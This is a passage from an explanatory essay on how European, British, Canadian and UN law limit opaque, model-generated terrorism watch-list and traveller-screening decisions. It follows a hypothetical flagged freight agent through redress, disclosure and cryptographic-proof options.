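A less obvious weakness is that the reviewer, the head of the TSA, may know nothing about the model. The reviewer is somewhat independent because he or she does not run the TSC, but still starts from the TSC's recommendation. If the nomination describes only "a pattern of travel and payments", the file may not mention a model. The appeals court reviews that same file, so its judges could uphold the listing without learning that software had suggested it. Even if Lenz wins, removing his entry does not remove what the model learned from it. If Lenz is a foreigner, his challenge fails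 at the notice condition, before the other conditions matter.

The internal re-check, which seems to produce most removals, would also be less effective. It works when an official reopens a file and finds that a fact is false, out of date or about somebody else. An official who reopens Lenz's file will find that he did pay the firm in Beirut and buy his tickets late, and that the model still gives him 0.93.

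## European limits on automated screening of travellers

American courts have mostly considered what the government owes people like Lenz after officials have listed them. European Union law also limits the software that can flag them in the first place. If Lenz, an American, books a flight from Newark to Hamburg, the airline sends his booking to a German government office before he lands, and a computer there checks it for signs of terrorism or serious crime.

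An EU directive from 2016 requires automated screening of passengers on all flights into and out of the EU. A Passenger Information Unit in each country receives the booking data, called a passenger name record (PNR), which includes the traveller's name, route, contact details, payment method and booking date. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of the law. The EU's highest court upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (CJEU, 2022), but only by reading strict limits into it.

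### What the screening may look for

The unit's computer looks for the traveller in existing databases and tests the booking against "pre-determined criteria", such as a rule that flags anyone who pays cash for a one-way ticket to a certain town. If either check produces a hit, a member of staff reviews it and decides whether to send it to the police or another authority.

The directive allows Passenger Information Units to use "relevant databases", which could have meant almost any data a government holds. The CJEU ruled that the units may use only databases of people or objects that authorities are seeking or have under alert. Otherwise, it reasoned, a government could build a detailed profile of people merely because they intended to fly. A unit can see when Lenz bought his tickets, but it may not examine his payments to the Beirut shipping firm.

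Screening criteria must target people whom officials might reasonably suspect, and must take account of facts both for and against a traveller. They may not rely on race, religion or political opinion, even indirectly, so a neutral-looking rule is unlawful if it puts people of one religion at a particular disadvantage. Staff also have to review the criteria regularly and use their experience to reduce false positives. If a rule flagged late bookings, for example, they might have to make an exception for people who have flown the same route for work every month for years.

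### Why the Court excluded self-learning systems

The CJEU gave two reasons for keeping self-learning systems out of this screening. The first is that the criteria must be "pre-determined", and they are not if software can change them or their weights "without human intervention or review".

The second reason is opacity. The Court wrote that it might be impossible to understand why such a program had produced a hit. Staff could not then review the hit properly, and the traveller might lose the right to an effective remedy, which Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees. The Court was particularly concerned that travellers would be unable to show that a result was discriminatory.

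These reasons do not exclude the same programs. If an agency trains and tests a neural network, then freezes it before use, the first reason may not apply, because the network no longer changes itself. The second still applies, because the network is just as opaque as one that keeps learning. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, connects the exclusion with the requirement that the criteria be pre-determined, which favours the narrower reading, that only programs that change themselves are excluded. A government could argue that it satisfies this requirement if an official approves each new version.

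The broader reading fits the rest of the judgment better. Staff must check whether each hit gives grounds for reasonable suspicion, and travellers must be able to understand how the criteria work. Even a frozen neural network with 400 inputs would make both very difficult. A points card with weights drawn from past cases could pass under either reading if officials had examined and approved it.

The Court wrote that such technology "may" deprive people of a remedy, which leaves room for travellers to succeed in a challenge without examining how the model works, for example by correcting a factual error. The Court's argument about staff is stronger, because staff have to decide on a hit before hearing from the traveller.

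A machine-generated entry could also get around the exclusion. If an intelligence service lists Lenz because of an opaque score, and the Passenger Information Unit then finds his name on that list, the unit has only matched a name, which requires no self-learning system. The Court required the lists to rest on objective and non-discriminatory factors, so Lenz could argue that an unexplained resemblance is not such a factor. But he would have to find out where the entry came from, which the unit might not know either.

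### Five wrong hits out of six

The error figures before the Court came from the European Commission's review of the directive. Staff who checked the computer's hits in 2018 and 2019 found that it had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified.

Staff thought another authority might need to examine the other 100 people, but the figure does not show that they were terrorists or criminals. It also combines the two comparisons, so it does not separate mistakes caused by confused names from those caused by the criteria. Like the American figures for name matches, it leaves out anyone the computer missed.

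The digital rights network EDRi argues in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* that the figure for wrong flags should be ample evidence that the screening is unsuitable. The CJEU accepted that the errors limited the system's usefulness, but replied that the system had already identified passengers who presented a risk. When very few travellers are real targets, most flags will be wrong even if the software is fairly good, so the figure alone does not prove that the screening is unsuitable. Whether the screening is worthwhile depends on what the hits led to and how much the checks burdened the people whom staff cleared.

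Because of these errors, the Court relied heavily on human review and held that the suitability of the whole system essentially depends on that review working properly. Staff must examine every hit individually and by non-automated means. They may pass a hit on only if they find something that could raise a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, and must hold it back if they have reason to think the result is discriminatory. Each country must give them clear, objective criteria and keep records so that others can check their work. When the police later make a decision that significantly affects the traveller, they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the automated result.

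The high rejection rate is some evidence that reviewers did more than approve whatever they received. The TSC's rate is far lower, but other officials have already reviewed the nominations it receives, while European staff reviewed raw hits. A hit on a behavioural criterion is also harder to check than a mistaken name match, and the rejection rate does not show how often reviewers judged behavioural hits correctly.

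### What the traveller and the judge may see

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that, before a traveller sues, the authorities may keep the screening criteria and the program that applies them secret. But they must make sure the traveller can understand how the criteria and program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. Once the traveller sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program operates. The traveller must be able to do so too, except where there is a threat to state security.

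This goes further for a judge than the American procedure, in which the file before the appeals court might contain no reference to a model. Lenz may benefit much less, because the exception for state security is likely to matter most in terrorism cases.

The traveller also has to know that the screening flagged him. If border police question him for an hour at Hamburg airport, he may assume they picked him at random. *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection regulators, recommends giving travellers comprehensive information, subject to some exceptions. Nearly three years after the judgment, the board was still calling for clear and precise rules to balance travellers' rights against the authorities' need for secrecy.

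### How governments responded

Most of the argument over compliance has concerned flights within the EU. The CJEU allowed a member state to screen all of these flights only while it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. The screening must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review the decision to impose it. Otherwise, the state must select particular routes or airports and justify its choice.

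Governments did not welcome the judgment. In 2022 the Council of the EU circulated a discussion paper citing "strong operational reasons" for continuing to screen flights within the EU. Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights* reports that several countries saw significant disadvantages in screening only some of these flights, and that the Council's presidency suggested looking for alternatives that might comply with the judgment. That November, members of the European Parliament complained that governments were trying to get around the ruling. The Commission assured them that governments intended to obey it, according to Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply*.

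In December 2022, BfDI's *EDPB calls for implementation of the judgment on the PNR Directive* (2022) reported that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had demanded immediate implementation of the judgment, and Germany's data protection commissioner urged his country to change its law quickly. In its 2025 statement, the EDPB again asked national legislatures to amend their laws "as soon as possible" and advised governments to review their choice of flights at least every six months.

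Countries can look for alternatives without breaking the law, and they may have changed their practice before their statutes. But because of the delay, Lenz cannot assume that each national law contains the protections the Court described. The dispute over flights has also produced little public information about the software, so outsiders cannot tell whether any unit ever used a self-learning system or had to give one up.

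### ETIAS and its watch-list

The EU plans to screen many foreign travellers before they leave home. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require people who do not need a visa, including Americans and Britons, to apply online. They will pay €20 for permission to visit 30 European countries, according to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*.

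ETIAS is not yet operating. The EU had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported that the launch had been postponed indefinitely. Corry's *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* (2026) attributes the delay to problems with the Entry/Exit System, a separate database of border crossings. By mid-October there was still no date, and Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) described a launch in 2026 as unlikely. The rules for ETIAS have therefore not been put into practice, and nobody can yet measure how often it will wrongly refuse people.

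Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, software will compare each application with EU police and migration databases, Europol and Interpol data, and two sources of its own:

- **Screening rules** compare the applicant with risk indicators set by a central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency. An indicator combines details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job. It may never rest solely on age or sex, or use information that reveals race, religion or political opinions.
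- **The ETIAS watch-list** names people suspected of terrorism or other serious crimes. It also names people whom officials have factual indications or reasonable grounds to believe will commit such crimes. National authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency, supply the names.

The screening rules are crude compared with the model that scored Lenz. They cannot use his payments or late tickets, but might flag him as a man in his forties from a certain city who works in transport. Thousands of harmless people would fit the same description. A resulting hit is not machine-generated, in the sense used here, if officials at the central unit choose the indicators from published statistics, but it may be if a model proposes them. The PNR judgment would not automatically forbid using a model this way, because the Court was interpreting a different law.

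If nothing matches, ETIAS will grant permission to travel automatically. If there is a hit, the central unit first checks whether it concerns the right person, and then a national unit takes over. Its staff may ask the applicant for documents or an interview. The ETIAS regulation forbids them to refuse an applicant automatically because of a risk indicator and requires an individual assessment. A watch-list hit also leads to an assessment, but some other hits, such as an existing alert banning a person from entry, require a refusal.

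Lenz can appeal against a refusal in the country that made it, under that country's law. This gives him a formal decision to challenge, which the United States denies most foreigners. But if several countries have information about him, one of them decides after consulting the others. It must refuse if any of them gives a negative opinion, so the official who signs the refusal may have no power to change it.

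### When a score already counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone. An agency might avoid the rule by having software produce a score and an employee sign the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023, in a case about a bank that refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and that the bank had made the decision.

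The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the bank almost always refused applicants with a low score. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the applicant would have had no protection. The bank could have said that its employee made the decision, and it did not know how the score worked. SCHUFA did know, but could have denied deciding anything.

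Watch-listing divides the work in the same way. If one agency gives Lenz a score of 0.93 and another nominates nearly everyone above 0.80, the first agency could not, under this reasoning, avoid responsibility by pointing to the second. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, so a judge would need to know how often officials depart from the score and why.

Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a decision is solely automated unless human oversight is more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a profile without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer with a "reject" button and only Lenz's score would have the authority but not the data. The guidelines are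 much harder to apply when a reviewer reads the whole file but still defers to the software.

In February 2025, the Court held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such a counterfactual explanation may give her little to argue with. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

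The two judgments leave a gap. The GDPR guarantees this explanation only for automated decisions, so an agency that adds a reviewer with real influence may no longer have to give it. Lenz would get a better review but could lose his right to learn how the score worked, even though the score might still have persuaded the reviewer.

### Which authorities have to obey

The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet judgments concern the GDPR, which does not cover police work against crime. A separate directive for the police also restricts solely automated decisions, but its right of access does not include an explanation of a decision's logic. Governments can limit access further to protect investigations.

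| Source of the limits | Police | Border authorities | Intelligence services protecting national security |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNR judgment | Yes, when they use PNR results | Yes, when they use PNR results | They may not use PNR data for general monitoring |
| SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet | Not directly, though a similar ban on solely automated decisions applies | Generally, including a decision to refuse ETIAS permission | No |
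| AI Act | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | Not for systems used exclusively for national security |

The last column matters most for watch-lists because intelligence services supply many of the names. Even when all three sets of rules apply to a border officer, the officer may be acting on an entry from an agency that isn't bound by any of them.

### The AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates systems according to their use. It classifies as high-risk several police uses and software that assesses the security risk posed by someone entering the EU. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, notice automation bias, and override or stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

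The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right does not depend on the decision being fully automated, so it could close the gap in the GDPR. But other EU or national laws can restrict it, which gives governments room to withhold explanations in security cases.

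European law forbids using AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality. This comes close to the American ban on listing people because of a hunch. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Police would probably break this rule if they judged solely from Lenz's score of 0.93 that he would commit an attack. They could use the software if they started from a foreign service's report that he had paid for detonators.

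The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending EU regulation, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems only days before they were due to apply. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses relevant here.

| Rule | Date of application |
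|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crimes solely from a profile | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems in policing and border control | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 in the original Act, with its present effect unclear |
| Rules for AI in ETIAS and other large EU databases, if in service before August 2027 | 31 December 2030 in the original Act |

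The right to an explanation is outside the chapter that the EU postponed, so someone could argue that it already applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so a government could reply that the right does not yet apply to any system.

Police and border authorities also get exceptions after the rules take effect. They register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see, so Lenz could have a right to ask about a system without being able to learn from any public record that it exists. Two people must normally confirm a match from remote facial recognition before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can exempt these authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

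### What a refused traveller receives

European visa refusals give some idea of how these rights might work in practice. In 2020 the Court of Justice decided a case about two people whom the Netherlands had refused visas to visit family. Hungary had objected to one and Germany to the other. Both applicants received a standard form stating that one or more countries considered them a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. The form did not identify the objecting country or the kind of threat.

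The Court ruled that a refusal must name the objecting country and the specific ground, with the essence of the reasons where appropriate. It must also tell the applicant which authority in that country to contact. The applicant had to challenge the objection in Hungary or Germany, and could not ask a Dutch court to decide whether it was justified.

An ETIAS refusal will also use a standard form, which must state which of the regulation's grounds applies, such as a security risk, and explain how to appeal. The regulation requires enough information to enable an appeal, and Lenz could use the visa judgment to ask for more than the name of a category. If he were told only "security risk", he could do little more than deny it, like an American who gets a vague letter about a No Fly listing.

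A fuller answer might state that Germany objected because of his payments to a Beirut shipping firm. He could then send the invoice to the right authority and, if it upheld the objection, hire a German lawyer. He would be better placed than most foreigners on the American Terrorist Watchlist, who never learn that there is anything to answer. But if Germany had relied on a foreign service's warning, and that service had relied on a model, the answer could be correct about the country and the payments without anyone in Germany knowing that the warning was based on a score.

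## Testing an entry when the evidence and the model are secret

If officials will not show Lenz the evidence against him, someone else may be able to test it for him. Governments have set up several ways to do this, designed mostly for secrets such as an informant's name or an intercepted call. A secret model makes this harder, because someone can read the whole file and still not know what to ask about the score.

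### A summary the suspect can answer

The strictest rule on what a suspect must be told comes from Britain. From 2005, the home secretary could impose a control order on anyone the government had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The harshest orders came close to house arrest. Three men challenged theirs because judges had relied on evidence the men never saw. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), known as *AF (No 3)*.

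Following a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, Lord Phillips held that suspects must learn enough about the allegations to give "effective instructions" to the lawyer who represents them in the secret part of the hearing. They need not learn the sources or every detail. If the government alleges that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can offer an alibi or explain why he was there. If he hears only general assertions, and the case rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on secret evidence, the hearing is unfair however strong that evidence is.

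In *Kashem*, American judges instead read the secret files and decided that telling the four men more would have made no difference. Lord Phillips thought experienced judges could often decide this correctly, but he argued against letting them. He reasoned that reasonable suspicion is such a low standard that it can rest on a misreading of innocent facts, which the suspect may be the only person able to explain. He added that people who receive no explanation will resent the result, as will their families.

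Lord Hoffmann agreed to the outcome only because the European judgment bound Britain. He thought that judgment was wrong because evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is irrefutable. He also warned that a system that freed a thousand guilty men for fear of convicting one innocent man might not protect the public. His argument is strong when the secret evidence is a recording of two men planning an attack, but weaker when it is a score, because a judge who reads "0.93" cannot know whether there is an innocent explanation.

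The government can still refuse to disclose the essential allegations, but it then cannot rely on them, and the judge must quash the order if they are crucial to it. In an earlier case, Baroness Hale said that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, found they could disclose more than they first thought.

Lenz could not count on this standard for every kind of listing. Lord Phillips limited it to cases where the consequences are at least as severe as those of a typical control order, so it might not cover extra searches at an airport. The government also writes the summary and may leave out that a model contributed.

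### A lawyer who cannot ask the client

A special advocate is a lawyer with a security clearance who represents a suspect in a closed hearing. The advocate can talk freely with the suspect before reading the secret material, but needs the court's permission to do so afterwards. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009), a British appeal court gave guidance that special advocates may also consider whether they need further documents and whether the suspect should receive a summary.

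The House of Lords quoted a judge, Duncan Ouseley, as saying that special advocates can usually expose unreliable evidence and contradictions, and suggest innocent interpretations. But they cannot supply an explanation that only the suspect knows. Lenz's advocate might suggest that his payments were for freight, but would not know about the invoice and could not ask him for it.

By June 2009, 38 people had been under control orders, and seven of them had absconded. These figures do not show how often a special advocate changed the result. The special advocates in *AF (No 3)* told the court that disclosure to the suspects themselves was important in practice, even though admitting that they could not fully make up for secrecy reflected poorly on their own role.

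The suspect's own lawyer could read the secret evidence instead, after getting a security clearance. American lawyers have done this for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, and the court in *Kashem* accepted that it might be appropriate in some cases. Lenz's lawyer might already have the invoice after months on his case. But the lawyer normally may not discuss the secrets with him, and even an innocent question can reveal them. Lenz could guess why his lawyer was asking whether he knew of another man with his name. The government also decides who receives a clearance, and Lenz must find and pay a lawyer willing to apply for one.

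Having a judge read the file alone is the cheapest and most secure option. The judge can notice when an allegation has no evidence behind it, but hears only the government's explanation of the other allegations. Lord Phillips considered it unsatisfactory to rely on a judge alone, however able, to tell an overwhelming case from a misunderstanding.

### Canada's no-fly appeals

Canada lets judges combine these methods. Under its Secure Air Travel Act, a minister can list people on reasonable grounds to suspect that they would threaten transport security or fly to commit a terrorism offence. Each time a listed person tries to fly, the minister decides whether to order a closer search, refuse boarding or do nothing. The minister must also review each listing every 90 days.

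A person refused boarding can ask the minister to remove them from the list and then appeal to the Federal Court. Unlike an American appeals court reviewing a TSA order, the judge may consider new evidence, so Lenz could submit his invoice even if the minister had never seen it.

Bhagat Singh Brar and Parvkar Singh Dulai used this procedure after airlines refused to let them board in Vancouver. The Federal Court appointed two experienced lawyers as amici curiae ("friends of the court"), with nearly the same role as special advocates, and gave the men detailed summaries of the secret evidence. It then upheld both listings. In *Singh Brar v. Canada (Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness)* (2024), Justice David Stratas of the Federal Court of Appeal read the unredacted evidence, dismissed the appeals and called the procedures "well beyond adequate".

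The men objected that the Act does not require a judge to appoint an amicus. Stratas replied that judges need flexibility because some listings rest entirely on public information. He added that his court would overturn a decision if the judge failed to appoint an amicus when one was needed. In February 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear either man's case, according to paNOW's *Supreme Court will not hear constitutional challenges of Canada’s no-fly regime* (2025). Its docket for *Bhagat Singh Brar v. Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness* shows that it also refused a motion to appoint amici.

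Two defeats are too few to show how often the procedure corrects a mistake. Its main weakness is that it protects the listed person only to the extent that the judge chooses to use it well and the person can pursue an appeal after being kept off a flight.

### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people it associates with al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIL). Governments must freeze the assets of anyone listed and stop them from travelling. In 2001 the Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, and the European Union froze his assets without telling him the evidence. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him in 2008 because he had been unable to defend himself or get a proper court review.

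The judgment put pressure on the Security Council, because European governments might not keep enforcing a list when their courts could strike down individual entries. In 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Kadi applied, and the UN removed him in 2012. The following year the Court of Justice ruled for him again. It held that the authorities must substantiate at least one sufficient reason for a listing, and that they had produced no evidence for the allegations against Kadi.

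The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, questions the applicant and sends a report to the Security Council committee that runs the list. A recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless all the committee's members reject it or one of them refers it to the full Council. According to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024), the committee had decided 102 cases through this process by September 2024. It granted 71 requests (70 per cent) and refused 31.

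The success rate among applicants shows that an outside reviewer can get many people removed from a terrorism list that relies partly on intelligence. As with American redress, it does not show how much of the list was wrong. The Ombudsperson can also question applicants after hearing from governments, which special advocates usually cannot do. This gives the Ombudsperson a better chance of finding out that there are two men called Viktor Lenz.

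The Ombudsperson depends on governments to cooperate. In the two cases completed in the six months to September 2024, seven states never replied to requests for information. Some governments that had proposed a listing gave only their position on the delisting request. The office had 22 standing arrangements for access to classified information, which leaves out most countries. It received no new applications in those six months, and the Ombudsperson thinks many listed people may not know they can apply. The Security Council has extended the office until June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024).

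### Questioning a score

A special advocate can ask an intelligence officer how an informant knew about Lenz's payment and whether the informant has lied before. If the case rests on a score, the officer may know only that the software produced 0.93, and disclosing the model would not make it any less complicated.

Kroll, Huey and colleagues explain in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do by reading its code. The code for a learned model may reveal only how the model was trained, not the rule it learned. The advocate therefore needs both an expert who can run the model and suitable cases to run it on. Kroll and colleagues suggest that courts could appoint technical experts as special masters, who carry out tasks for a judge that require specialist knowledge.

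| Who tests the entry | What they could do about a model | What they would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Lenz, from a summary | Correct or explain the facts the model used | Any way to test how it combined them |
| A special advocate | Have an expert run the model on altered data | The invoice, unless Lenz mentioned it beforehand |
| His own lawyer, with a clearance | Do the same, perhaps already knowing about the invoice | A cleared expert, and money to pay one |
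| A judge alone | Ask the agency for test results | Anyone to point out which tests the agency avoided |
| A Canadian judge with an amicus | Order summaries and consider the invoice as new evidence | Technical help, unless the court arranges it |
| The UN Ombudsperson | Ask Lenz about the payments | Power to make a government admit that it used a model |

The expert could find out whether the model wrongly flags many people without knowing who is a terrorist. Suppose the agency runs its model on the records of every freight agent who works with Beirut, and it flags 20 per cent of them. Nobody believes that one in five is a terrorist, so nearly all of those flags must be wrong. The expert would learn little from this test about how many plotters the model misses, but Lenz's advocate mainly needs to know how often it flags people like Lenz by mistake.

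The test needs enough people. If the expert can examine only 50 such agents chosen at random and the model flags 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 33 per cent.

### What the agency would have to keep

The *Ibrahim* case showed that testing an entry depends on which records still exist. Each record behind a score would let a tester check something different.

| Record | What a tester could do with it |
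|---|---|
| The inputs exactly as the model received them | Find a payment that belongs to the other Viktor Lenz |
| The version of the model and its supporting software | Reproduce the score of 0.93 |
| The threshold on that date, and who set it | See whether the agency had just lowered it |
| Error rates for comparable people | Judge how much a flag proves about a freight agent |
| The reviewer's reasons, written before seeing the score | See whether the other evidence was enough |
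| The score with the disputed input removed | See whether the flag depends on that input |

The supporting software matters because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, the same code can behave differently with another version of a program it relies on. If the model uses random numbers, the agency must also keep the seed, the starting value from which the software generates them.

In Lenz's case, the last record would show that removing either the payments or the late tickets takes him below the threshold. The agency would have to state which values it substituted for the disputed input, since the result depends on them. Someone would still have to read the invoice to learn that the payments were innocent.

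Lenz could see some of these records without learning much about the rest. Even the inputs about him can be sensitive, because he knows whom he paid but may not know that the agency has the payment records. His advocate could see everything, but neither of them could be sure that the records were genuine, because an agency can rewrite a log like any other computer file.

### Proving that the agency followed a fixed rule

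Kroll and colleagues proposed a way for an agency to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. Their method uses cryptographic commitments, each a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the agency cannot later pretend that the string came from a different file.

Suppose the agency's rule is *f*, which includes the model and the threshold. Lenz's data are *x*, and the result is *y*. The procedure would work as follows:

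1. The agency fixes *f* before it scores anyone, computes a commitment *A* to it, and publishes *A* with a date, for example in the Federal Register.
2. When it scores Lenz, it computes a commitment *B* to *x* and a commitment *C* to *y*.
3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that *y* = *f*(*x*). This is a calculation that convinces anyone who checks it that the three sealed files fit together, without revealing what any of them contains.
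4. If Lenz sues, a judge can order the agency to open the commitments. The judge's expert uses a digital key to check that the files are the ones the agency originally sealed.

To explain zero-knowledge proofs, Kroll and colleagues describe two millionaires who agree that the richer one will pay for lunch. They can find out who that is without either disclosing their wealth. In the same way, Lenz could learn that the agency had processed his data with the model it had publicly committed to, without the agency revealing the model.

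The agency could not quietly change the rule to catch Lenz after deciding that it disliked him. If it also had to fix the program's random seed in a way it did not control, it could not keep rerunning the program until it got the result it wanted. Kroll and colleagues call this consistency "procedural regularity". A proof could also show properties of the rule itself, for example that Lenz's score would have been the same with a different birthplace. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a related scheme that would let the public check that secret records comply with secret rules, and would prevent officials from backdating them.

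Lenz could receive a valid proof and still be on the list by mistake. If *x* contains a call to a bomb-maker made by the other Viktor Lenz, the agency can still prove that it applied the right rule to *x*. The proof also does not show that the threshold is sensible, that the model works for freight agents, or that a high score amounts to reasonable suspicion. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that an agency can apply a bad rule consistently.

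The method is also hard to extend to the people who use the model. An analyst may read an ambiguous message differently after seeing the score, and no calculation can prove that the analyst judged it fairly. The agency could commit to the analyst's written reasons, which would prevent anyone from changing them later but would not show that they were the real reasons.

The agency would need a new commitment for each retrained version of the model. Proving how it trained the model would take much more computation than proving how the model scored Lenz. An undated page from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the computation as prohibitive with one common type of proof, but also presents a method designed to reduce it.

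An agency could lose the key or refuse to open a commitment. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court might then assume the missing file would have hurt the agency's case, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. An American agency might instead invoke the state secrets privilege, so the law would have to settle in advance what happens when it does. The agency would also have to give a proof to every traveller it scored, because giving proofs only to flagged travellers would reveal the flag.

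### What an attacker could learn

Agencies object that disclosure teaches terrorists how to avoid detection. Kroll and colleagues accept that this risk can justify secrecy. Tax cheats who know which entries on a return lead to an audit can change those entries and keep cheating. But the risk depends on what the agency discloses and to whom.

| Disclosure | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|
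| The model and threshold, to the public | Test invented bookings until one scores below 0.80 |
| The model and threshold, to a judge or special advocate | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
| The facts used against one person, to that person | Avoid those habits, and learn what the agency can observe |
| How often the model wrongly flags freight agents | Avoid posing as a freight agent |
| How often it misses plotters in each occupation | Choose the occupation with the most misses as a cover |
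| The effect of removing one input, to the person flagged | Change that behaviour on the next trip |
| A zero-knowledge proof | Learn nothing about the rule from the proof itself |

The objection is strongest against publishing the whole model or answering unlimited questions about altered inputs. It is much weaker against letting a cleared expert examine the model, although lawyers and experts can leak secrets too. Publishing false positive rates reveals far less than publishing where the model misses plotters, so an agency should not treat all error rates as equally sensitive.

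Kroll and colleagues note that a sign is easier to game when the behaviour is easy to change and only loosely connected with what the agency wants to find. A bomber can book a ticket earlier with almost no effort, but he will find it much harder to avoid all contact with detonator suppliers if he still needs detonators. A model that would become useless once people learned it looked for late bookings was probably relying on a weak sign to begin with.

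Secrecy does not fully protect a model that flags airline passengers for searches, because a terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights and note who gets searched. Kroll and colleagues recommend adding random checks, which would make these tests less useful. Suppose the airport searches everyone the model flags and 10 per cent of everyone else. A member who flies three times without a search knows that the model did not flag him on those trips, but he still faces a 10 per cent chance of a search when he carries a bomb. Random searches also burden innocent people, but a search takes minutes, while a watch-list entry can last for years.

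### A ban on listing people because of a score alone

An agency could avoid much of this trouble by using scores only to decide whom to investigate. Any nomination would then rest on facts that Lenz could answer and a special advocate could question without an expert.

Canadian law already leans this way. Stratas wrote in the Federal Court of Appeal that hunches and guesses, "educated or otherwise", cannot justify a listing. Officials need objective facts, and inferences from those facts, that connect the person with the suspected travel. He was not considering a model, and without an explicit ban a government could argue that a score is an inference from Lenz's payments and tickets.

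The ban would leave off the list some plotters whom the model flagged but investigators could not confirm. In the earlier mass-screening example, the model flagged 90 plotters and about 100,000 innocent travellers. If investigators found independent evidence against 60 of the plotters, the ban would keep the other 30 off the list, along with most of the innocent travellers. Few people would defend listing everyone flagged, since that would add more than 3,000 innocent people for each additional plotter.

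The choice is harder after investigators have narrowed the search, as in the example where the model flagged 90 plotters and only 10 innocent people. If investigators again confirmed 60 plotters, the ban would leave 30 plotters off the list to spare at most 10 innocent people. Anyone who supports the ban in this case must accept a real loss of security for the principle that a person should be able to answer a concrete allegation. The agency could reduce that loss by continuing to investigate the 30, but one of them might board a plane in the meantime.

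The ban would also require about 110 analysts to work full time for a year if each of the 100,090 people flagged in the mass-screening example took two hours to investigate. The agency could reduce this work by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more plotters.

Analysts might get around the ban by adding a token fact to the file. If the rule required only "some other evidence", Lenz's one ambiguous message would be enough. The facts other than the score must therefore meet the legal standard by themselves. The agency would also have to ask foreign services whether their warnings came from a model, or it could import the same score labelled as a warning. Some services would refuse to answer, and the agency would have to decide whether to do without their warnings.

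A compromise would let a score justify a closer search for a short time, but not a ban on flying or a lasting entry. Canada's law already separates a search from a refusal to board and requires a review every 90 days. A flag could expire after 90 days unless an investigator found a fact that supported suspicion. The agency would also need a rule against renewing the flag on the same data.
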